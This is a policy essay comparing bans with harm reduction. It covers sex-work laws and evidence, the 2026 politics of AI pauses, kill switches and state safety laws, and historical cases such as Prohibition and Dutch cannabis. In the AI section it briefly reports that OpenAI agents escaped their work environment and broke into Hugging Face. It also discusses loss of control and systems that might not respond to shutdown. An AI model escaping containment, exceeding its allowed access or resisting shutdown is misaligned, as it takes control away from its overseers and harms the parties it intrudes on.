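Lucy Platt, who led the Cochrane review of needle programmes, also led the most influential review of the health evidence, *Associations between sex work laws and sex workers' health* (Platt, Grenfell and colleagues, 2018). It covered 40 quantitative and 94 qualitative studies, and pooled 20 of the quantitative ones to compare sex workers who had experienced repressive policing with those who had not. Repressive policing included arrest and prison as well as unlawful acts, such as extortion and police violence.

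| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or sexual violence from clients or others | 2.99 | 1.96 to 4.57 |
| HIV or another sexually transmitted infection | 1.87 | 1.60 to 2.19 |
| Sex without a condom | 1.42 | 1.03 to 1.94 |

An odds ratio of 2.99 means that the odds of violence were about three times as high among those whom the police had treated this way. All the studies were observational, and most surveyed people only once, so they cannot show whether the police treatment or the violence came first. Women who work on the street meet more police and more violent men than women who work in flats, which could explain part of the association. Few studies recorded whether an arrest was for sex work or for something else, such as drugs.

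None of the review's 40 quantitative studies measured the effect of a purchase ban alone or of decriminalisation, though campaigners often cite the review against the Nordic model. The quantitative results mainly support leaving sellers alone, which most modern abolitionists also want police to do. The case against punishing buyers comes from the interviews, in which sex workers described following nervous clients to isolated places and having less time to judge them. Those accounts come from several countries and are probably right about how punishing buyers can endanger sellers, but they cannot show how often it does.

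Later work has not filled the gap. *Sex Worker Health Outcomes in High-Income Countries of Varied Regulatory Environments* (McCann, Crawford and Hallett, 2021) found better health among sex workers where the trade was legal or decriminalised, though such countries differ in other ways. *Systematic review of sexual violence against sex workers* (Püffel, Orbay and colleagues, 2026) drew on 207 studies with 157,991 participants and estimated that 26.3% had experienced sexual violence in their lives. The review had too little data to test whether the legal model made a difference. Only 15 of the studies came from places that punish only buyers, and one came from a place with full decriminalisation.

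### The French law in Strasbourg

In 2016, France began punishing people who buy sex, repealed its offence of soliciting and set up a programme to help people leave prostitution. In 2019, 261 people who sold sex there asked the European Court of Human Rights to find that the ban on buying sex violated their right to private life. The court's *Case of M.A. and Others v. France* (2024) sets out both camps' arguments at length.

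The applicants said that the law had reduced the number of clients, so sellers had less income and could no longer afford to turn anyone away. The remaining clients could then demand lower prices or sex without a condom. One man said that his hourly rate had fallen from €200 to €100 at most. A woman who had found clients on the street now had to work through online advertisements, and because her French was poor, she depended on intermediaries to write them and answer calls. In a survey that the applicants' supporters cited, 38% of sex workers had found it harder to insist on condoms since the law, and 6% had found it easier.

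Abolitionist groups replied that violence and poverty had always been part of prostitution. They argued that the old soliciting offence had already driven it underground, and that nobody had reliable figures showing that conditions had become worse since. They also claimed that no prostitute had been killed in Sweden since it banned buying sex. In 2013 a former partner killed Eva-Marree Kullander Smith, a Swedish sex worker and campaigner. Her death contradicts the claim unless the claim covers only killings by clients.

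The court ruled unanimously for France in July 2024. It accepted that the ban interfered with the applicants' private lives, but it gave France wide freedom to choose its policy because European countries disagreed so much about prostitution. It declined to decide whether prostitution can ever be consensual, and it found no agreement on whether the law had caused the harms the applicants described. It told France to keep the policy under constant review. Abolitionists celebrated the ruling as a vindication, although the court had decided only that France was entitled to try the policy. A country that chose full decriminalisation could probably rely on much of the same reasoning.

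### Trafficking, health and work

Each way of describing the trade has brought in different allies. Campaigners who describe it as trafficking or violence attract police forces, Christian groups and governments that want to look tough on organised crime. From 2003 the United States required organisations that took its HIV money to adopt a policy against prostitution, and in 2005 Brazil gave up about $40 million rather than comply. These allies can want things that abolitionist feminists do not, as Butler found with the National Vigilance Association. Researchers told the European Court of Human Rights that purchase bans had been used as a cover for deporting migrant sex workers, and other groups said that France had given asylum-based residence permits to only 4% of identified trafficking victims in 2018.

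New Zealand's sex workers won government money, respectable partners and eventually a law by arguing in terms of health. After the Strasbourg ruling, STAR's *Sex workers are raging and mobilising* (2024) reported the protest from Munich, where the International AIDS Conference was meeting. The UN's experts split over whether to frame the issue as one of violence or health. According to Diplomat Magazine's *Geneva and Strasbourg on the same line about purchase of sexual acts* (2024), Reem Alsalem, who reports on violence against women, welcomed the ruling, while the UN expert on the right to health had told the court that decriminalisation was "the most effective way to protect sex workers' rights". But health was also the argument for the Contagious Diseases Acts, and governments can still use it to justify compulsory testing.

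Describing the trade as work attracts trade unions and leads to practical demands such as sick pay. Belgium has taken this approach furthest. It decriminalised sex work in 2022, and since December 2024 a separate law has let sex workers sign employment contracts with sick pay, maternity leave and a pension. Employers need official approval and must install an alarm button, and employees can refuse any client or act without losing their jobs. The law does not cover the self-employed. Abolitionists object that it turns pimps into managers, while supporters answer that managers already existed and now have duties.

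Framing the case around work seems to have hurt the applicants at the European Court of Human Rights. The right to private life usually gives sexual freedom strong protection, but the judges were not persuaded that this protection applied, because the applicants were essentially complaining that they could no longer practise a profession.

### Paid acts online and the Scottish bill

On July 1, 2025, Sweden widened its ban to cover paying for sexual acts without physical contact, such as a webcam performance or a video made to order. The payment must have been a condition of the act, so buying a video that already exists remains legal (Government of Sweden, *A stronger protection against sexual violations*, 2025). The change also extends the offence of procuring to remote acts, which could affect the people and companies that help performers sell them (Ullberg and Jonsson, *New rules on the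 purchase of sexual acts*, 2025).

The justice minister, Gunnar Strömmer, argued that the law should treat remote and physical purchases alike, Euronews (2025) reports. Performers said the change could push them towards less safe work. An online performer has no client in the room, so the usual arguments about assault and infection are much weaker. The extension makes most sense to people who think buying sex is wrong in itself. It had wide support in parliament, and the Liberal minister for gender equality also defended it. Strömmer's Moderate Party and the Liberals had both voted against the original ban in 1998.

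France has also considered restricting online platforms, but sex workers there won changes to the bill in autumn 2026, according to the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance's *Sex Workers in France Successfully Amend a Proposed Law*.

The abolitionists lost in Scotland. In May 2025 Ash Regan, a member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced a bill to punish buyers, repeal the offence of soliciting and give people who sell sex a right to support. In January 2026 the committee that examined the bill split four to four and called the evidence contested, although its members agreed that prostitution is violence against women and children (Scottish Parliament, 2026). The committee unanimously criticised Regan for not properly engaging with concerns about the bill, and National Ugly Mugs, a charity that warns sex workers about dangerous clients, welcomed that criticism.

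Parliament rejected the bill on February 3 by 64 votes to 54. The government also regarded prostitution as violence against women but said there was too little time left to fix the drafting (Wilson 2026, *MSPs vote down Ash Regan's prostitution bill*). Labour and the Conservatives supported the bill, as did six rebels from the governing Scottish National Party, according to The Herald. Eleven members did not vote, one more than the margin of defeat.

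Regan's supporters were divided. The Christian Institute, a religious campaign group, supported punishing buyers but opposed lifting the penalties on sellers (*Holyrood rejects prostitution Bill aimed at criminalising ‘sex buyers’*). Sex workers' groups treated the vote as a win, and Decriminalize Sex Work's *A Win for Sex Worker Rights* (2026) credits months of campaigning. But the defeat also means that soliciting on the street is still a crime in Scotland. Regan's bill would have repealed that offence, and the sex workers' groups that opposed her bill want it repealed too.

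## AI: the calls for a ban, the calls for rules, and what each has won

The Scottish vote left in place a penalty that both sides wanted to remove. The camps in the AI debate also agree on some things, and by late 2026 a few bills had supporters in both. Pause advocates have collected tens of thousands of signatures and have one ambitious bill in Congress, but no country has banned or paused the development of advanced AI. Regulatory reformers, by contrast, have won laws in three American states and the European Union. Most of these laws require companies to publish safety plans and report accidents, but let them decide whether to build more powerful systems.

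### From a lasting ban to disclosure

The strictest demand is a permanent ban on superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put into a bill in September 2026. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, had published a Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025 that called for a ban until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

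PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants companies to stop developing the most advanced models now, before anyone gets close to superintelligence. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, development should resume only when people can prove it is safe and keep it under democratic control.

Others want to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm has time to catch up. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and would have to slow down too.

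The mildest demands are that companies publish safety plans, report serious incidents and let outsiders test or audit their models. These measures would not limit the pace of AI development.

President Trump has resisted most of what both camps propose. He told the United Nations in September that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won the race would simply win, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He also wants to rename AI "super intelligence", because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. A White House document about "super intelligence" may therefore be about ordinary AI models, while Sanders and Casar use the term for something far more capable.

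### Why they disagree

Supporters of a ban mainly warn about losing control of AI. Sanders told reporters that if the companies' leaders admit they are losing control of their products, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced ones. Some of the companies' employees agree. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said in support of the bill that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity." Casar made the more ordinary argument that no other industry gets to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

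Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the benefits in medicine and elsewhere are very large, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He thinks people should not treat the danger as a fixed probability, because it depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and release their models. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

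Amodei and PauseAI agree that nobody should build a technology that can't be made safe. They disagree about what to do while nobody knows whether AI can be. PauseAI wants companies to wait for proof, while Amodei thinks they can find out by building carefully. A statement by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, complicates Amodei's position. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He was arguing about speed, but a pause advocate could reasonably ask why companies should only slow down, rather than stop, while those problems remain unsolved.

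The other main disagreement is over whether the United States should pause before there is an international agreement. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a compulsory American pause without one because China could carry on. Sanders also thinks the United States and China have to cooperate, and compares the task to the nuclear treaties Reagan negotiated with Gorbachev, but his bill would pause American development while the government pursued an agreement. Amodei wants talks with China too, along with continued limits on the export of advanced chips.

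Reformers give more modest reasons. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored a bill on shutting down dangerous systems, said that AI will keep advancing "and it should", as long as people can still control it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach".

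### What the ban side has won

In March 2023, FLI published an open letter asking all AI companies to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people signed. No company paused, and no government forced one to. Elon Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

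The letter helped start a movement. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, has said that she took the word "pause" from it and that polls showing wide public agreement with the idea inspired her. But she wanted an indefinite pause from the beginning, rather than a six-month one.

FLI's 2025 statement was simpler than the letter and drew a wider range of supporters. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes its signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The more than 50,000 signatories included religious leaders, politicians from the left and the right, and five Nobel laureates. The statement sets no deadline and places no duty on anyone, so it cannot fail as visibly as the letter did.

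The Sanders–Casar bill would write the demand for a ban into law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system could meet the second test without being better than people at most things.

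The bill would ban such systems permanently. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to send the department their plans before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

Roll Call describes a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify their own functions. This list might matter more than the definition of superintelligence, because companies have already added safeguards to models on sale when they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but a strict reading of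 the list could cover products that millions of people use, much as the 0.5% limit in the Volstead Act covered ordinary beer.

The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and it will lapse if it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses (Parekh 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0*). Sanders and Casar could reintroduce it, but Trump could veto it, and many Democrats prefer milder rules.

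In Britain, ControlAI, a group that campaigns to ban superintelligence, drafted a private member's bill. Such bills come from individual members of Parliament and seldom become law without the government's help.

### Votes against data centres

Opponents of AI have had their clearest victories in local votes on data centres. Voters in 10 states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres on November 3, 2026, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

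The voters' reasons had little to do with superintelligence. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among opponents' complaints. In an AP-NORC poll that Cappelletti cites, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

Earlier in 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium on building new AI data centres until Congress passed safeguards. Congress has not passed the moratorium. It would limit the computing power available for AI, whereas a company that loses a local vote can build in another county. The local votes probably raise the industry's costs and make politicians nervous, but they do not by themselves slow the development of more capable models.

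### What the reformers have won

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that a law based on a model's size and cost would miss smaller models used in risky settings.

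Its main provisions have since come back separately. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the safety plan but dropped the shutdown and audit requirements. Illinois brought back the audits in July 2026. The shutdown requirement reappeared in Congress the same month, in a bill that has not passed.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a company's own published account of how it tests for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. The table compares these laws with the EU's AI Act. The New York dates come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois dates come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

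| Law | In force | What large developers must do | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Outside audits, permission to train or release a model |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Outside audits, permission to train or release a model |
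| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | Permission to train or release a model |
| EU AI Act | In stages from 2025 | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most powerful models, report serious incidents, secure the models | The pace of development |

The state laws let a company decide how much danger is acceptable, provided it publishes its plan and follows it. SB 53 limits the plan to catastrophic risks, meaning roughly a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does a billion dollars of damage. New York's legislature originally wanted to forbid companies to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that provision was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. The fines are small for companies of this size, at most $1 million for a first violation in New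 York.

The EU's law is stronger on paper. It bans a few uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Duties on the makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those companies and, in serious cases, require them to restrict or withdraw a model. But in 2026 European lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

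It is too early to say whether any of this has reduced harm. The oldest of the state laws has been in force for eleven months. Incident reports could also rise at first simply because companies have to file them.

Politics has moved in the reformers' favour. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin (2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*) reported in October that the fund had received no new donations in the previous quarter, and that funds favouring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money.

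### The government holds back two models

The Trump administration imposed the most forceful American restriction on AI so far, and did so without a new law. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily show the government their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, officially because of their skill at hacking. Anthropic could not restore them until July 1. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

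Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in its title. If so, it is licensing without published standards, so companies can't tell in advance which abilities officials will object to, and the public can't check whether officials treat rival companies alike. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Export law also covers only what the government can treat as an export, which makes it poorly suited to most of the harms that either camp worries about. Still, officials showed that they could keep a finished model off the market within days.

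### The companies ask to slow down

Anthropic and OpenAI had their own reasons for alarm that summer. OpenAI's agents escaped the environment they were supposed to work in and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. Axios reports that OpenAI paused some work on its most advanced models in response.

On July 28, 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They argued that the world might need more time to deal with new risks, but that competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI development. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* puts the number of signatures at 1,224.

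The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the employees' statement does not call for a stop or a pause. The employees wanted governments to be able to slow development, which requires ways to verify that others are slowing down too, but left open whether governments should do so. A pause would require the same tools, so someone who wanted an immediate halt could sign alongside someone who only wanted the option. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also discussed the need to slow development.

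Amodei went further in September, calling for a slowdown and proposing three steps. He said companies should admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with nearly the same access as employees. He also wanted democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of development together, and the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman and Musk also backed a slowdown, while Trump rejected it, according to IBTimes UK's *Three AI Titans, One Terrifying Warning* (2026).

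On September 29 Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive, writing that the accord encouraged other companies to take steps like Anthropic's embedded evaluators. In October a federal Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and commissioned a report on risks including loss of control. That report may matter more than the accord if it leads to rules, but neither has yet created any legal duties.

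In November Amodei proposed legislation with five parts. The first three (risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators) extend measures reformers had already won in some states. The other two concern the speed of development. One would limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Amodei suggested a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days. The fifth part would let the government block training it judged too risky.

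Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every six months and needs each model's help to start work on the next. A wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch that cycle to about eight or nine months. In practice, people and older models could keep working during the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller. The wait is literally a pause, but a short one that ends on a date set in advance, whereas PauseAI's pause would end only when someone had shown that continuing was safe.

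### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The accusation is that big AI companies want rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. In his September essay, Amodei says Anthropic had already faced this accusation for supporting regulation. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

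Suspicion is reasonable because a speed limit would make it harder to overtake the leading companies, and continued export controls would hold back Chinese competitors. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that both countries want, has disagreed with Amodei all year about China and open-source AI. Huang also has an obvious financial interest, so asking who stands to gain cannot settle the dispute.

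However, a limit on the most advanced models would bind Anthropic and OpenAI before anyone else. The laws passed so far also exempt small companies. New York's, for example, covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It is hard to prove that Yandle's bootleggers lobbied, whereas the AI companies lobby openly and the uncertainty is whether they would profit. One test would be whether Anthropic keeps supporting provisions that cost it more than its competitors once a bill has a chance of passing.

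### Bills and declarations with supporters in both camps

On July 23, 2026, the Democrat Ted Lieu joined Moran in introducing the AI Kill Switch Act. According to BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), the act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system. Companies with AI systems would have to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", and would have to report serious failures. The government would write a plan for responding to incidents, with steps ranging from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown.

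ControlAI, which wants to ban superintelligence, supported the bill even though it would not stop anyone from building a more powerful model. So did the Alliance for Secure AI, which later declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar ban. Reformers can see a shutdown switch as an ordinary safety feature, like an emergency brake, while ban campaigners can see it as a first step towards the power to stop development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had made a similar argument a month earlier, when he told the BBC that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake.

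Like an emergency brake, the bill helps only if someone notices the danger in time and the system still responds, and pause advocates worry most about a system that would not respond.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) had an even stranger mix of endorsers, including PauseAI, ControlAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders. In September Sanders attended a conference on AI with Republicans including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Like the alliance of feminists and religious conservatives against cloning, this one joins partners with different goals. A teachers' union, for example, may care mostly about jobs and classrooms. So far the partners have only had to agree on a declaration, which is much easier than agreeing on the text of a law.

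### PauseAI and PauseAI US

While some pause advocates were finding new allies, PauseAI, the best-known pause organisation, was falling out with PauseAI US. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and volunteers set up national groups in more than a dozen countries. One of these was PauseAI US, which Elmore runs. Both organisations wanted an international agreement to pause the development of the most advanced AI.

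Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US relied on winning its full demand. PauseAI US tells donors that most of its good effects will probably come from making more moderate safety measures possible, which depends on the radical flank effect. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes make a somewhat similar case for PauseAI, arguing that a broad social movement would make governments more likely to act. But they add that PauseAI US is a distinct entity "with a different leadership team and approach".

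Elmore and PauseAI differed in their approach to people who work at AI companies. Elmore has written on X that it is wrong to work for these companies or defend them, and that there is no "right" way to deliver that criticism, because the people who hear it are doing wrong. PauseAI wanted to criticise what companies do without condemning the people in them. It thought many people in AI safety were beginning to come round to a pause, and wanted to make it easy for them.

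The question of tone became more urgent in April 2026, when someone attacked Altman and his home. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes the scrutiny protest groups faced afterwards. PauseAI condemned the attacks as morally wrong in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* and presented such dialogue as the way to win.

Later in 2026 PauseAI told its volunteers that it no longer endorsed the current leadership of PauseAI US. It said that attacking people's character was incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence, and that the movement would not win by vilifying people it was trying to bring into negotiations. It added that Americans were still welcome to work with it.

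PauseAI conflates harsh criticism of someone's character with violence. People who believe that a company is endangering everyone will naturally have opinions about those who run it. The practical argument against such criticism is stronger. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had just asked for the means to slow down, and several had supported an outright ban, so a movement that treats all of them as wrongdoers may lose some of its most persuasive witnesses. Elmore's approach might still attract more committed volunteers, and neither organisation has published evidence that would settle the question.

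The split also came when neither side had much money. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) argues that grassroots groups are badly underfunded compared with the rest of the AI safety field. *One year of PauseAI UK* reported that the group had funding only until the end of June 2026. Elmore has said that FLI, whose 2023 letter gave the movement its name, has funded both PauseAI and PauseAI US.

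## When bans lasted and when harm reduction lasted

The campaigns over AI are only a few years old, so nobody can say yet which of their gains will last, but the older disputes have run long enough to compare. The table compares the main reforms in those disputes by what a camp won, how long the win lasted and how it affected the harm.

| Reform | Win | Duration | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
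| US national ban on alcohol | Large: a constitutional amendment that 46 of 48 states ratified | Short: under 14 years | Mixed: people drank less, but the liquor was more poisonous |
| US state liquor stores and licences | Large: most states adopted one or the other | Long: since 1933, though states have loosened the rules | Mixed: safer liquor, but drinking later rose |
| Needle exchange | Moderate: 93 countries have a programme, many of them small | Long: since the early 1980s, though aid cuts have closed some | Good for HIV, with about a third less risk among users; uncertain for hepatitis C |
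| Portugal's drug decriminalisation | Large: a national law | Long: 25 years so far | Probably good, but treatment grew at the same time |
| Drug decriminalisation in Oregon and British Columbia | Large but easy to reverse: a ballot measure and a three-year exemption | Short: about three and a half years, and three | Small: fewer arrests, no clear change in deaths |
| US bans on lotteries | Large: federal laws backed up the states' bans | Long: nearly seventy years | Unknown: nobody measured the gambling |
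| Norway's ban on private slot machines | Large: the government beat the operators in court | Long: 19 years so far | Good: far fewer people played, and helpline calls fell by two-thirds |
| Total ban on human cloning, in the US Congress and at the UN | Very small: no federal ban, and a non-binding declaration | Nothing to repeal | None visible: privately funded research stayed legal in most US states |
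| Britain's ban on cloned births | Large: a law that left research legal | Long: 25 years so far | Unclear: no confirmed births, but none in countries without a ban either |
| Sweden's ban on buying sex | Large: a national law that several countries copied | Long: almost 28 years so far | Disputed: less street prostitution, but perhaps more indoors |
| New Zealand's decriminalisation of sex work | Narrow: 60 votes to 59 | Long: 23 years so far | Probably good: most workers surveyed felt better able to refuse clients |

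Both camps have wins that lasted for decades and wins that collapsed. How long a win lasted is weak evidence about harm, which nobody measured for the lottery bans. There are several competing explanations for why some reforms lasted, and each is hard to reconcile with at least one case.

### How many people already used it

A ban should last longer if few people want what it forbids. Prohibition fits this pattern, since many Americans still wanted to drink and the ban was repealed. So does Sweden's ban on buying sex, which few Swedes had ever done and which is still in force.

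Alvin Roth, an economist who won the Nobel Prize for his work on designing markets, studies "repugnant transactions", his term for deals that some people want to make and others want to forbid. Stanford University's *What happens when markets collide with morality?* (2026) describes a contrast from his new book. American law punishes both drug dealers and hired killers severely, yet drugs are widespread and murder for hire is too rare to appear in the national crime statistics. Part of the reason is that many people want drugs. In *A Nobel Economist Explains Why Some Markets Make Us Uneasy*, Roth adds that people probably won't call the police if they hear a friend ask for heroin, but might if the friend asks for a killer. The comparison is a little unfair, because a murder victim's family will want an arrest. Still, it suggests that a ban's success depends on bystanders as well as customers.

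*Forbidden Transactions and Black Markets* models mathematically how the chance of stamping out a black market depends on how many people disapprove of it and how willing they are to punish it. In the model, even mild penalties can end the trade if disapproval is strong enough. Otherwise, ending it becomes exponentially harder as the trade grows and ages.

A simplified example shows why size matters so much. Suppose that each time the number of dealers changes, there is a 40% chance the police have caught one and a 60% chance a new one has started. The chance that the trade dies out is two-thirds if it begins with one dealer, about 13% if it begins with five and under 2% if it begins with ten. If arrests were more likely than new dealers, the trade would eventually die out whatever its size.

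On this view, governments should ban things early. In 1984, for example, Congress let the Drug Enforcement Administration ban new drugs quickly in an emergency, without the usual rule-making procedure. Caulkins (2025) gives this example in *Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets*, a comparison of many kinds of ban for the Manhattan Institute.

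Norway's ban on slot machines held even though nearly a fifth of Norwegians had played them in the previous year. Perhaps how easily people can hide something matters more than how many people use it. A slot machine needs a public place and a steady flow of customers, while a bottle of whisky is easy to conceal.

The number of users also doesn't predict which countries choose a ban. *The New Dutch and German Drug Laws* describes a sudden rise in cannabis use, and later heroin use, among young people in both the Netherlands and West Germany. Surveys found equally puritan attitudes to drugs in the two countries. In the 1970s the Dutch decided to tolerate small amounts of cannabis, while West Germany had toughened its penalties.

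Majority opinion is also an unreliable guide to whether a ban will last. *Popular repugnance contrasts with legal bans on controversial markets* (Roth and Wang, 2020) surveyed people in Germany, Spain, the Philippines and the United States, aiming for about 500 in each. Majorities in all four countries wanted surrogacy to be legal, although Germany and Spain ban it. The respondents came from paid online panels and judged an imagined couple, so their answers may not predict how they would vote. But a ban can evidently stand for years without much popular support.

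### Money for industry and government

Tax revenue explains the return of gambling better than it explains anything else in the table. MacCoun and Reuter (2001) point out in *Other Vices*, a chapter of *Drug War Heresies*, that illegal gambling and prostitution both troubled American city governments until the 1960s because of their ties to organised crime and corruption. The states then legalised much gambling, which raises money for them, but most kept prostitution a crime. The repeal of Prohibition also fits this explanation.

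Cocaine is hard to reconcile with the idea that industry influence keeps bans from lasting. In the 1890s the drug company Parke-Davis was still promoting it after respectable doctors had stopped prescribing it. MacCoun and Reuter, summarising their book in The American Prospect (2002), describe a company reference book with 240 pages on coca and cocaine, only three of which contained negative reports. The company also persuaded Sigmund Freud to praise its product. Congress restricted cocaine in 1914 with little hesitation, and the ban is still in force. The industry had money, but the government did not depend on it for revenue and doctors no longer supported it. India's ban on online money games is another exception, since the government gave up a large amount of tax, but that law is too new to count as lasting.

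### Lifting penalties and allowing promotion

Industry also affects what happens after a ban ends. *Drug War Heresies* finds that removing penalties for users has different effects from letting sellers promote a product, though people often call both "legalisation".

The main evidence came from the Netherlands, which in 1976 stopped enforcing its law against possessing or selling up to 30 grams of cannabis. Use among young people barely changed for seven years. Then coffee shops that sold cannabis began to multiply. A map of Amsterdam showed nine shops in 1980 and 102 in 1988. The shops also moved from back streets to prominent places and promoted the drug more openly. Among Dutch people aged 18 to 20, the share who had ever used cannabis rose from 15% in 1984 to 33% in 1992 and 44% in 1996.

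MacCoun and Reuter (2001), in *Evaluating alternative cannabis regimes*, compared the Dutch rise in cannabis use with surveys from Oslo and the United States, which both enforced their bans. Between 1984 and 1992 use was flat in Oslo and falling in the United States, so the Dutch rise looks like a result of Dutch policy. After 1992 use rose in all three places, so the later Dutch increase is weak evidence of the policy's effect. Helsinki also had a sharp rise around 1990 without any coffee shops. Promotion therefore probably caused some of the Dutch increase from 1984 to 1992, but nobody can say how much.

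The evidence on lifting penalties is broader. Twelve American states and two Australian jurisdictions reduced penalties for possessing cannabis without any clear rise in use. Caulkins cites later reviews that found more poisonings and more adult use, though some of these also cover full legalisation. Other reviews found small or inconsistent effects. It is probably fairer to say that lifting penalties had little effect than that it had none.

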